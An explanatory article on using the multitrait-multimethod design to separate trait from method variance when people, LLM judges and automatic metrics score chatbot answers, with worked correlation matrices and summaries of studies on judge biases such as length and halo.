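# Separating quality from scoring method in evaluations of AI output: the multitrait-multimethod design

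## Why can two scores of an AI output agree for the wrong reason?

The multitrait-multimethod design tests whether a score measures the quality it is named for. Researchers score several qualities by several methods and compare the correlations among all the scores. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the design in 1959 for tests of personality and ability. The problem the design addresses now also arises in evaluating large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Developers score what these models write by asking people, by prompting another language model to act as a judge (an LLM judge), or by running an automatic metric, which is a fixed computation on the text. Two of these scores can agree because they share a bias, although developers commonly take agreement as a sign that both are right.

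Suppose a developer asks a chatbot why bread rises and gets two answers. The short one explains in forty words that yeast ferments sugars in the dough and that gluten traps the resulting carbon dioxide. The long one takes two hundred words, adds some history of sourdough, and wrongly claims that salt feeds the yeast. A panel of people gives the short answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and the long answer 3 for both. An LLM judge gives the long answer 5 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and the short answer 3 for both. An automatic metric computes the share of words in a reference text that also occur in the answer, using a fact-checked reference for accuracy and a plainly worded one for clarity. A longer answer has more chances of a match, so the metric also scores the long answer higher on both. Over several hundred answers like these, the judge and the metric would agree well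 with each other and less well with the panel. A developer who trusted the two methods that agree would discard the panel's scores, which are the best of the three.

### Traits, methods and two kinds of error

In this design, a trait is a quality that someone means to score, here accuracy or clarity. A method is a way of producing the score, here the panel, the metric, or one judge with one prompt. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every test a "trait-method unit" because both the trait and the procedure produce systematic differences between scores. Differences that come from the procedure are method variance. They also pointed out that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. The judge's bonus for length is method variance in a score for accuracy, but length is close to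 being the trait itself for someone who wants to score verbosity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlate with word count at 0.87, while human ratings correlate with it at 0.44.

Random error is the part of a score that would change if the scoring were repeated, for example because a rater was tired or a judge's verdict varies between runs. Systematic error recurs each time. If a judge adds half a point to every answer, this systematic error doesn't affect the correlation between two sets of scores, because adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. Systematic error can distort the correlation when it differs from answer to answer in a repeatable way, as a bonus for length does.

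Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. That share includes repeatable error, so a biased judge can be highly reliable. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists whose correct verdicts were known by construction. The judge was biased towards acceptance, passing 10.4% of the items that were absent from the answers and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Yet a standard coefficient of internal consistency was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free ones (0.5231). Part of that match is coincidence, because scattered errors lower the coefficient while errors the judge repeats within an answer can raise it. In the data, these repeated errors look just like real differences between answers.

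Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the trait it is meant to measure. A score can be stable without having it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only register, format or word order, while others changed what the claim asserted. Human annotators decided which edits did so. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the surface edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the surface edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim.

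Two kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that score the same trait, such as a panel and a judge that both score accuracy. Discriminant validity is evidence that scores of different traits are distinct. Campbell and Fiske cite an old case in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which the psychologist E. L. Thorndike thought too high to be believable. They also place reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between two measurements of a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Agreement between two methods is therefore weaker evidence about the trait when the methods have more in common.

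### The score model

A small piece of algebra makes this exact. Put every score on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write it as a sum:

score = a × T + b × M + e

T is the output's level on the trait, M is what the method adds systematically, and e is random error. The weights a and b are the trait loading and the method loading. T and M also have variance 1, and the three parts are uncorrelated. The score's variance of 1 is then the sum of a², b² and the variance of e, and its reliability is a² + b². A judge with a = 0.6 and b = 0.6 has a reliability of 0.72, although the trait accounts for only 0.36 of the variance in its scores.

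Now take two methods' scores of one trait. Their covariance is the average of their product, and for standardised scores it equals their correlation, r. Multiplying the two sums out gives nine terms. Seven of them pair uncorrelated things, such as error with trait, and average to zero. What remains is

r = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' M parts. The product a₁a₂ is the trait part of the correlation, and b₁b₂ρ is the method part. If the two scores are of different traits, the trait part becomes a₁a₂ times the correlation between those traits, and the method part keeps its form.

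The assumption that T and M are uncorrelated matters here because length and quality often go together. Even in Zhu's answer bank, which he built to keep surface cues weak, the number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the number of correct items. So M should represent only the part of a length bonus that quality does not explain, which is hard to isolate in real data.

### Why method variance can lower or raise a correlation

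For the bread answers, we can assume that accuracy contributes 0.36 to the variance of each method's unstandardised accuracy score and random error contributes 0.28. The metric returns the same number for the same text every time, but its random error comes from accidents such as which synonym the reference uses. Without any bonus for length, each score has a variance of 0.64.

Suppose first that a length bonus adds 0.36 to the judge's variance and that the panel has no such bonus. The correlation between judge and panel changes as follows:

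- without the bonus: r = 0.36 / √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.56
- with the bonus: r = 0.36 / √(1.00 × 0.64) = 0.45

The bonus is uncorrelated with the panel's scores, so it doesn't change the covariance in the numerator. It only increases the variance of the judge's scores, which weakens the correlation.

Let the metric have the same length bonus as the judge, and compare those two:

- without the bonus: r = 0.36 / √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.56
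- with the bonus: r = (0.36 + 0.36) / √(1.00 × 1.00) = 0.72

When two methods share the bonus, it also adds to the covariance, so the correlation rises. Method variance unique to one method therefore lowers that method's correlations with other methods, while method variance that two methods share raises the correlation between them. *A New Perspective on Method Variance*, an organisational research article, gives the same rule and adds that each measure has its own mix of shared and unshared sources of method variance.

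In the developer's example, accuracy accounts for 56% of the variance in the panel's scores but only 36% in the judge's and in the metric's. The panel still looks like the odd one out, because it correlates at only 0.45 with each of the other two, while they correlate at 0.72 with each other. The judge and the metric also have higher reliability, at 0.72 against the panel's 0.56, because their length bonus is perfectly repeatable.

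Most real cases lie between no overlap and complete overlap. If the judge's bonus and the metric's correlate at only 0.3, the method part is 0.36 × 0.3, or 0.11, and the two scores correlate at 0.47. That is more than the 0.36 they would reach with unrelated bonuses, but less than the 0.56 they would reach with no bonuses at all. When two scores are made up alike, as these are, method variance raises their correlation overall only if ρ, the correlation between their bonuses, exceeds the correlation the scores would have without method variance. Noisy scores of a weakly measured trait are therefore the easiest to inflate. The method part can also be negative, as when one method rewards length and the other penalises it. *The biasing effect of common method variance*, by Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, works out the distortion algebraically for different levels of unreliability and true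 correlations between traits, and rejects the belief that it matters more in theory than in practice.

Not everyone in that field agrees. *Method Variance in Organizational Research* likens the idea that using one method automatically inflates every correlation among its scores to an urban legend, and traces bias to particular combinations of trait and method. The score model allows for this, because a judge's b can differ between accuracy and clarity. Evidence from LLM judges also suggests that bias depends on the trait being judged. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses. The judges chose the longer response more often than the humans did, by 6.5 percentage points when asked which response sounded more natural and by 1.4 points when asked which better met the request.

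The overall size of the length bonus depends on the judge and on how it is measured. Across all criteria in *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%. On overall quality, there was no real gap between judges and humans when the two lengths were within a quarter of each other, but the gap was 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long. Since longer responses also differ in content, Mikhailov and colleagues do not claim to have isolated verbosity. Adding empty padding to a response comes closer to isolating it. Using this test, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), using a different measure, found a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of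 open-ended questions, and warned against applying the result to other tasks and instructions. The scales are not comparable, and only a test on the texts at hand can show whether a given judge has a large length bonus.

### Why one correlation with human ratings is not enough

People usually check an LLM judge by correlating its scores of one quality with human ratings of that quality. Suppose the correlation is 0.60. In the score model, this gives one equation with five unknowns (two trait loadings, two method loadings and ρ), so many different combinations of values could produce it.

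A correlation of 0.60 between a panel's scores and a judge's scores can arise in different ways. In one case, the panel loads 0.80 on accuracy, the judge loads 0.75, and they share no bias. The correlation is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, all of it due to accuracy. In another, the panel loads 0.60 on accuracy and 0.50 on length, while the judge loads 0.50 on accuracy and 0.60 on length. The correlation is (0.60 × 0.50) + (0.50 × 0.60) = 0.60, and half of it comes from a shared bias toward long answers. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because the judge may be poor, but the panel may also be noisy or have a bias that the judge lacks.

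The second situation requires people to reward length too, and they may well do so. Chen and colleagues trained a predictor only on surface form, such as length, punctuation and formatting, to predict which of two MT-Bench answers people had preferred. It matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. People may have voted for length itself, or the better answers may have tended to share certain surface features. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a judge that used only surface form could agree with people fairly often on this benchmark.

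Statisticians often use the reliabilities of two scores to correct their correlation for random error, but this correction leaves any shared bias in place. It divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the judge and the metric in the bread example, this gives 0.72 / √(0.72 × 0.72) = 1.00. The agreement then looks perfect, although length accounts for half of it.

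Campbell and Fiske called two methods with one trait a "fragment" of the design, and complained that such fragments hid how much of the variance in test scores came from methods. Scoring a second trait, such as clarity, supplies the missing comparison. Suppose that accuracy and clarity are unrelated across the answers, and that the panel and the judge reward length in clarity scores just as they do in accuracy scores. The correlation between the panel's accuracy scores and the judge's clarity scores should then be zero in the first situation and 0.30 in the second, even though the correlation between their accuracy scores is 0.60 in both.

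## How is a multitrait-multimethod matrix built and read?

The full design extends the comparison of accuracy with clarity to every pair of scores. A researcher picks at least two traits and two methods, scores the same outputs on every trait by every method, and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Three traits and three methods give nine scores per output and 36 correlations.

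### Why validation needs both convergence and discrimination

Campbell and Fiske argued for using several methods because one set of scores is compatible with an unlimited number of explanations. They compared this to looking into a distorted room with one eye from a fixed point, where rooms of many different shapes would cast the same image on the retina. A second viewpoint rules out most of those shapes, just as a second method rules out most explanations of a score.

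Proposing a trait implies that it differs from other traits, and that claim needs testing as well as the agreement between measures of the trait. A test can therefore fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Both this test and a companion test of mental alertness had subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with mental alertness subtests that used a different kind of task at 0.29 to 0.40. Someone who saw only the first set of correlations could have reported modest convergence, but the second set gives no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

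Convergence is also easier to establish than discrimination. Campbell and Fiske accepted agreement between two clearly distinct methods as a satisfactory minimum for convergence, but a researcher can only show that a trait is distinct from the other traits in the matrix. For example, a judge's accuracy scores might be distinct from its clarity scores but indistinguishable from politeness scores, which the study did not collect.

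### The four kinds of entry

Each entry in the matrix is the correlation between two scores that share the trait, the method, both or neither. The score model gives an expected value for each of these four kinds of entry. Here φ is the correlation between two traits, and a, b and ρ have the same meanings as before.

| Entry | Original term | Value in the score model |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | monotrait-monomethod | a² + b² |
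| Same trait, different methods (validity coefficient) | monotrait-heteromethod | a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ρ |
| Different traits, same method | heterotrait-monomethod | a²φ + b² |
| Different traits, different methods | heterotrait-heteromethod | a₁a₂φ + b₁b₂ρ |

These formulas assume that each method has the same two loadings for every trait, and that the same method part enters all of that method's scores. This is a simple case of the additive model that Marsh and Bailey describe in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*.

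The reliabilities go on the main diagonal, where an ordinary correlation table has ones. Researchers estimate them separately, for example by repeating the scoring. In a matrix of three traits and three methods, nine of the 36 correlations are validity coefficients, nine compare different traits within one method, and 18 compare scores that share neither trait nor method. Trochim notes in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that those 18 should usually be the lowest. When two traits share a method, b² enters their correlation in full because both scores contain the same method bias.

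### The criteria, applied to a matrix from 1959

Campbell and Fiske collected matrices from earlier research. One of the smallest comes from G. D. Mayo, who compared peer ratings of intelligence and effort with objective test scores of the same traits for 166 people. Validity coefficients are in bold and reliabilities are in brackets. Empty brackets mark reliabilities that Mayo did not report.

| | Peers: intelligence | Peers: effort | Objective: intelligence | Objective: effort |
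|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers: intelligence | (0.85) | | | |
| Peers: effort | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Objective: intelligence | **0.46** | 0.29 | | |
| Objective: effort | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | |

**Convergence.** The validity coefficients should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to encourage further work. Mayo's values of 0.46 and 0.40 meet this criterion. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for a matrix that fails it: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing.

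**Discrimination across methods.** A validity coefficient should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but they found that published data often failed to meet it. Mayo's matrix also fails, because peers' ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with the objective measure of effort, which equals one validity coefficient and exceeds the other.

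Benchmarks for AI systems can fail in the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the rankings. One benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, is meant to measure social bias, but its rankings correlated more strongly with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues adapted the criteria instead of building a full matrix, because benchmark designers do not cross every concept with every method.

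**Discrimination within a method.** A score should correlate more strongly with another method's score of the same trait than with the same method's scores of other traits. Mayo's objective measures meet this criterion because they correlated with each other at only 0.10, but the peer ratings fail it because they correlated at 0.66. The likely cause is halo, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate traits.

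Campbell and Fiske expected failure on this criterion to be typical. For a more favourable test, they used ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits, made by assessment staff, by teammates who had lived with the trainees for six days, and by the trainees themselves. Even there, no trait consistently met the criterion in the full matrix. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, give another example, in which five raters scored four dimensions of performance. On average, different raters' scores of the same dimension correlated at 0.42, one rater's scores of different dimensions at 0.52, and different raters' scores of different dimensions at 0.29. Subtracting 0.29 from the first two averages gives rough estimates of 0.13 for what was specific to a dimension and 0.23 for halo.

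Desai and colleagues found cases where AI benchmarks that shared a design element, such as the score format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept.

**A consistent pattern.** The correlations among traits should follow the same pattern whichever methods produced them. If people's scores for accuracy and clarity correlate more strongly than their scores for accuracy and concision, the judge's scores should show the same ordering. Mayo's two traits have only one correlation within each method, so there is no pattern to compare. For the trainee psychologists, Campbell and Fiske compared the 231 correlations among the 22 traits in the teammates' ratings with the same 231 in the self-ratings, and the two sets correlated at 0.84. So the teammates and trainees largely agreed on which traits go together, although they often disagreed about how much of a trait a given trainee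 had.

Pass rates from a recent application to LLM output suggest how much harder the discriminant criteria are to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 tests of scores for six personality facets, with three pairs of methods. The simulators are language models that play users with given personalities. The validity coefficient was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It exceeded the correlations between different facets scored by different methods in 79%, and the correlations between different facets scored by the same method in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68%, with an average validity coefficient of 0.73. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst on the discriminant criteria. This may be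 partly because those two facets are close in meaning, and traits that really are correlated are harder to tell apart by any method.

Each pass or failure also depends on comparing two estimates, both of which contain sampling error. Campbell and Fiske warned that a sample of 124 would produce some exceptions by chance. The user simulator tests used 75 personas at a time, so a single failure there could also be due to chance.

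### Four criteria or five?

The 1959 paper has four criteria, and Schmitt and Stults also count four, but Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute five guidelines to it in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. Their extra guideline is that the average correlation between different traits should be similar across methods. A large difference suggests that some methods have much more method variance than others.

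This extra guideline doesn't follow from the pattern criterion as Campbell and Fiske wrote it, although Marsh and colleagues call it a corollary. Campbell and Fiske made up a matrix to illustrate their criteria, and they judged that it met the pattern criterion very well even though the general level of correlation differed. Two methods can put the trait correlations in the same order while one makes every correlation higher. The guideline is still useful because a difference in level is often the clearest sign of halo.

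Trochim also lists five rules, but his additional one is that reliabilities should be the highest values in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske treated a gap between the reliabilities and the correlations within a method as further evidence of discrimination, but didn't make it one of their four criteria. Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, gives only three rules of thumb. One is to detect method variance by checking whether different traits correlate more highly within a method than across methods. Anyone who claims that scores "meet the Campbell-Fiske criteria" should therefore list the criteria they used.

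### Accuracy, clarity and concision by three methods

In a worked example, a panel of people, an LLM judge and an automatic metric each score several hundred chatbot answers for accuracy, clarity and concision. Every pair of traits correlates at 0.30, and the loadings are the same for all three traits:

| Method | Trait loading | Method loading | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
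| Judge | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Metric | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

The judge's large method loading could represent a bias towards formal wording, which raises its scores on all three traits. The human raters have a weaker bias, perhaps towards a friendly tone. The metric compares each answer with reference texts and gives higher scores to answers that use the reference writers' vocabulary. At first these three biases are unrelated, so ρ is zero for every pair of methods.

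Four entries show how the calculation goes:

- people's accuracy and the judge's accuracy: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- people's accuracy and the judge's clarity: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.14
- people's accuracy and people's clarity: 0.8² × 0.30 + 0.3² = 0.28
- the judge's accuracy and the judge's clarity: 0.6² × 0.30 + 0.7² = 0.60

The rest follow in the same way. In the full matrix, P stands for people, J for the judge and M for the metric.

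| | P acc. | P clar. | P conc. | J acc. | J clar. | J conc. | M acc. | M clar. | M conc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P accuracy | (0.73) | | | | | | | | |
| P clarity | 0.28 | (0.73) | | | | | | | |
| P concision | 0.28 | 0.28 | (0.73) | | | | | | |
| J accuracy | **0.48** | 0.14 | 0.14 | (0.85) | | | | | |
| J clarity | 0.14 | **0.48** | 0.14 | 0.60 | (0.85) | | | | |
| J concision | 0.14 | 0.14 | **0.48** | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.85) | | | |
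| M accuracy | **0.40** | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.09 | 0.09 | (0.41) | | |
| M clarity | 0.12 | **0.40** | 0.12 | 0.09 | **0.30** | 0.09 | 0.24 | (0.41) | |
| M concision | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.40** | 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.30** | 0.24 | 0.24 | (0.41) |

All nine validity coefficients are well above zero, and each is more than three times as high as the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. The scores therefore meet the tests for convergence and for discrimination across methods. The human scores also meet the test for discrimination within a method, because they correlate at 0.48 and 0.40 with the other methods' scores of the same trait and at only 0.28 with human scores of other traits. The metric's scores meet it too, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.30 for the same trait and 0.24 for other traits.

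The judge fails because its accuracy scores correlate more strongly with its own clarity scores (0.60) than with people's accuracy scores (0.48). Of the 0.60, 0.11 comes from the real relation between accuracy and clarity, and 0.49 comes from the judge's bias. A developer who had checked the judge against people one trait at a time would have found a correlation of 0.48 for each of the three traits, and might have thought that the judge could score them separately.

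The pattern criterion cannot be tested here because every pair of traits has the same correlation. The average correlations that Marsh and colleagues compare do differ, at 0.60 for the judge, 0.28 for people and 0.24 for the metric. Trochim states the rule on discrimination within a method more strictly, requiring a validity coefficient to exceed all correlations between different traits within any method. Taken literally, his version would also fail the agreement between people and the metric, because 0.40 is below the judge's 0.60, even though the judge's scores were not used to calculate that agreement. The original wording compares each score only with others from its own method, so it correctly attributes the failure to the judge.

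A method can fail this criterion without being biased. Suppose an unbiased judge has a trait loading of 0.9 and the traits correlate at 0.80. Its scores of different traits then correlate at 0.9² × 0.80 = 0.65, while its validity coefficient with the metric is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The judge fails because the traits are highly correlated and the metric is noisy. Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability in one test might exaggerate the apparent method variance in another.

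The reliabilities also reverse the ranking of the judge and the metric in the worked example. Before correction, the judge correlates more highly with people, at 0.48 against 0.40 for the metric. Neither shares a bias with people, so the usual correction for random error is valid here, and it raises the correlations to 0.61 for the judge and 0.73 for the metric. The metric's main weakness is noise, which a developer could reduce by averaging over several reference texts.

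### When the judge and the metric share a bias

Now suppose that the reference texts also use formal wording. The metric then rewards some of the same answers as the judge for the same irrelevant reason, and the two method parts correlate at 0.5. This adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14 to every correlation between a judge's score and a metric's score:

| Judge and metric | Unrelated biases | Biases correlated at 0.5 |
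|---|---|---|
| Same trait | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Different traits | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Gap | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The validity coefficient has risen by almost half and is now higher than the metric's correlation of 0.40 with people's scores, although neither method scores any trait better than before.

The gap does not move, because the shared bias raises both kinds of correlation equally. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the method part:

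(a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ρ) − (a₁a₂φ + b₁b₂ρ) = a₁a₂(1 − φ)

For the judge and the metric this is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, whatever the value of ρ. For people and the metric it is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. This measure correctly shows that the metric still agrees better with people than with the judge about the traits.

Campbell and Fiske described the same effect without the algebra. When two methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise, but the validity coefficients stay about as far above the others as before. One can then still judge what they called "relative validity", meaning shared variance that is specific to a trait and goes beyond what the methods share. They doubted that anyone could hope for more in practice.

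The gap is smaller than the trait part of the correlation (0.30 for the judge and the metric) because subtraction also removes what the traits share. If accuracy and clarity correlated at 0.80, the gap would shrink to 0.06 even with the same loadings. Campbell and Fiske therefore advised including at least two traits expected to be independent.

Scores from the judge and the metric alone are not enough to identify a bias they share. Their correlations of 0.44 for the same trait and 0.23 for different traits would also arise if the two methods had unrelated biases and stronger trait loadings, and the traits correlated at 0.52. The people's scores help to decide between these explanations. The correlation for different traits is 30% of the correlation for the same trait when people are compared with either other method, but 52% when the judge is compared with the metric. The traits are the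 same in each case, so the extra correlation probably comes from the methods.

That comparison would also fail if all the methods shared a bias. Campbell and Fiske discuss a matrix in which verbal and pictorial items each tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. Across the two formats, scores for the same kind of fact correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, and scores for different kinds at 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Philip Vernon attributed about 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor. That factor could have been broad technical competence, or an effect of the multiple-choice format and skill at taking tests. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required more varied methods and more independent traits.

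### When the comparison fails

Schmitt and Stults report that critics found three implicit assumptions in the criteria: methods influence all traits equally, traits do not correlate with methods, and methods do not correlate with one another. The judge and the metric violate the third assumption, and the gap between their correlations remains, but it may not remain if the other two are violated. *The Analysis of the Multitrait Multimethod Matrix* reanalyses a published matrix and shows that violated assumptions had led its original interpreters to faulty conclusions.

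A bias that affects only one trait is the hardest to detect. Suppose the judge and the metric both reward answers with many figures in them, but only when they score accuracy. Their other biases are again unrelated, and the shared bias replaces some random error, adding 0.14 to their correlation on accuracy. The validity coefficient for accuracy rises to 0.44, but the correlations between different traits stay at 0.09. The gap widens from 0.21 to 0.35, so the shared bias looks exactly like better measurement of accuracy.

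People's scores are less help this time. They would still correlate at 0.48 with the judge's accuracy scores and at 0.40 with the metric's, as they do for clarity, while the judge and the metric would agree unusually well only on accuracy. A careful reader might suspect a shared bias, but the same three correlations would arise without one if the trait loadings for accuracy were 0.66 for people, 0.73 for the judge and 0.61 for the metric. People would then be worse at scoring accuracy than clarity, and the other two methods would be better. The correlations between different traits scored by different methods would differ between the two explanations by only 0.02 to 0.03. With 300 answers, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 0.06, which is too large to distinguish them. A better test would be to check the facts in the answers, or to add figures that leave an answer no more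 accurate.

A bias can also push scores on different traits in opposite directions, as a bias about length might. Suppose that the judge and the metric both score long answers too high on accuracy and too low on concision, with loadings of the same size as before but opposite signs. If the two biases correlate at 0.5, the validity coefficients for both traits rise from 0.30 to 0.44, while the correlation between the judge's accuracy scores and the metric's concision scores falls from 0.09 to −0.05. The gap between the validity coefficients and that correlation more than doubles, to 0.49, so a shared error about length can be mistaken for excellent discrimination between accuracy and concision.

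In 1967 Campbell and his colleague Edward O'Connell found that a shared method tended to raise correlations in proportion to the correlation between the traits, rather than by a constant amount. In the multiplicative model that Kenny describes, a correlation depends on the similarity of the traits times the similarity of the methods. Under this model, if greater similarity between the judge and the metric raised their validity coefficient from 0.30 to 0.44, their correlation between different traits would rise from 0.09 to only 0.13. The gap between the two correlations would grow from 0.21 to 0.31, while their ratio would stay the same.

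The evidence does not favor one model for all data. *Additive and Multiplicative Method Effects in Applied Psychological Research* compared three models on 17 published matrices and found that each fitted some of them well. Kenny judges from the few available comparisons that additive models appear to work better. The additive model predicts a constant gap and the multiplicative model predicts a constant ratio, so it makes sense to calculate both before crediting a larger gap to better scoring.

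## What should count as a trait, a method and a unit when AI outputs are scored?

Before collecting scores, an evaluator has to decide which qualities to score, which scoring methods to cross them with, and what each row of data represents. Each choice changes the correlations in the matrix, and some mistakes cannot be fixed later.

### Traits that can come apart

Two traits need definitions that a rater could apply separately. One way to check this is to describe an output that is high on one trait and low on the other. This is easy for accuracy and clarity, because an accurate answer can be hard to follow and a clearly written one can be false. It is much harder for helpfulness and overall quality, since most people would count helpfulness as part of quality. Scores for those two would correlate strongly under any method, so evaluators would learn little about the methods if the scores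 failed the discriminant criteria.

One name can also cover two traits. Chen and colleagues split overclaiming into scope, meaning how many situations a claim covers, and strength, meaning how firmly it commits to them. Deleting "may" from a claim raises its strength without changing its scope. All seven judges in their study responded more often to changes of scope than to changes of strength, by an average of 12 percentage points, a difference that a single score for overclaiming would have hidden.

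The traits must also vary separately in the sampled outputs. Strong systems often write answers that are both accurate and clear, while weak ones fail at both, so accuracy and clarity correlate in a sample that mixes strong and weak systems. This correlation narrows the gap between the validity coefficients and the correlations between different traits.

An evaluator can break the link by constructing outputs. Start with a correct, clear answer, then change a fact, the wording, or both:

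| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and releases gas, which the gluten traps. | The gluten traps what the yeast, the dough's sugars being fermented, releases: gas. |
| Inaccurate | Yeast ferments salt in the dough and releases gas, which the gluten traps. | The gluten traps what the yeast, the dough's salt being fermented, releases: gas. |

Using equal numbers of each version makes accuracy and clarity uncorrelated. All four sentences have 13 words, so a bonus for length cannot explain a difference between their scores.

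Someone still has to check that each edit changes only what it should. Chen and colleagues point out that this depends on the trait, since making the register more formal, for example, changes a claim's tone but not its relation to its evidence. The size of an edit is not a reliable measure either, because changing two words can reverse a verdict that would survive the rewriting of a whole paragraph. Chen and colleagues required agreement of at least 0.75 among their human annotators, and used separate model families to write, verify and judge the edits.

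Constructed answers may contain cruder faults than real ones, and their correlations describe only the constructed set, so an evaluator should report those correlations separately from results on natural outputs. An evaluator can instead search a large pool of natural outputs for answers that are accurate but unclear, but this distorts the correlations if the search relies on scores from a method under test. Contreras used the consensus of LLM judges to choose 300 of 2,500 responses for human rating, and cautioned that the resulting agreement figures come from a deliberately varied range of scores. If such a selection made a judge's scores 1.5 times as spread out, their correlation with human ratings would rise from 0.48 to about 0.63, although neither method had improved.

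### How different two methods are

For an LLM judge, the method includes the model, the prompt, the rating scale and the material the judge sees. It also includes whether the judge scores all traits in one reply or each in a separate call, since scoring them together may encourage halo effects. Changing any of these creates a new method, but the amount of new evidence it provides depends on what stays the same.

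When one model scores an output under two prompts, the same trained network produces both scores, so a learned bonus for length or formal wording can enter both. A person and a model have less in common, though they may still share some biases. The judge in the worked example has loadings of 0.6 on the trait and 0.7 on its bias. If its biases under two prompts correlate at 0.9, the two sets of accuracy scores correlate at 0.36 + 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.80, and more than half of that comes from the bias. The judge's correlation with people is much lower, at 0.48.

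The statistical model in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a judge's prompt variants as repeated measurements of one quantity, each with its own distortion. Averaging over the variants gives a steadier estimate of how that judge rates the output, but any bias common to all its prompts remains.

Changing the model is a larger step, especially across model families. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after he removed differences in how they used the scale. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several constructs. On average, differences between texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variance in a construct's scores, and for integrity they accounted for 13%. The rest of the variance includes differences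 in how severely the models scored. Those differences don't affect correlations, so these percentages overstate the disagreement that a multitrait-multimethod matrix would show.

Even models from different families can rate more like one another than like people. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings were more strongly related to one another than to expert ratings. This difference may come partly from the material, because the experts watched videos of the lessons instead of reading transcripts. An evaluator who wants to compare people with models should show both the same material.

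### An experiment on rating scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the effect of the rating scale alone. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Every rater scored every item on every scale and could give fractional scores, so only the numerical range changed. The LLM judges also scored all 5,497 items in the full benchmarks.

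The researchers converted all scores to a common range and compared each judge's own scores across the three scales. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when the scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one set is consistently higher. Average agreement was 0.949 on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, but 0.740 on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, where the small model Mistral-7B reached only 0.479 and Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.868. The judges ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so some of the disagreement may be random error rather than an effect of the scale.

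Changing the scale still mattered less than changing from models to people. On MT-Bench, agreement between the judges' and the students' average scores was 0.517, 0.570 and 0.470 on the three scales. Averaging reduces random error, which should have helped this comparison more than the one between single judges' scores, but its agreement was lower.

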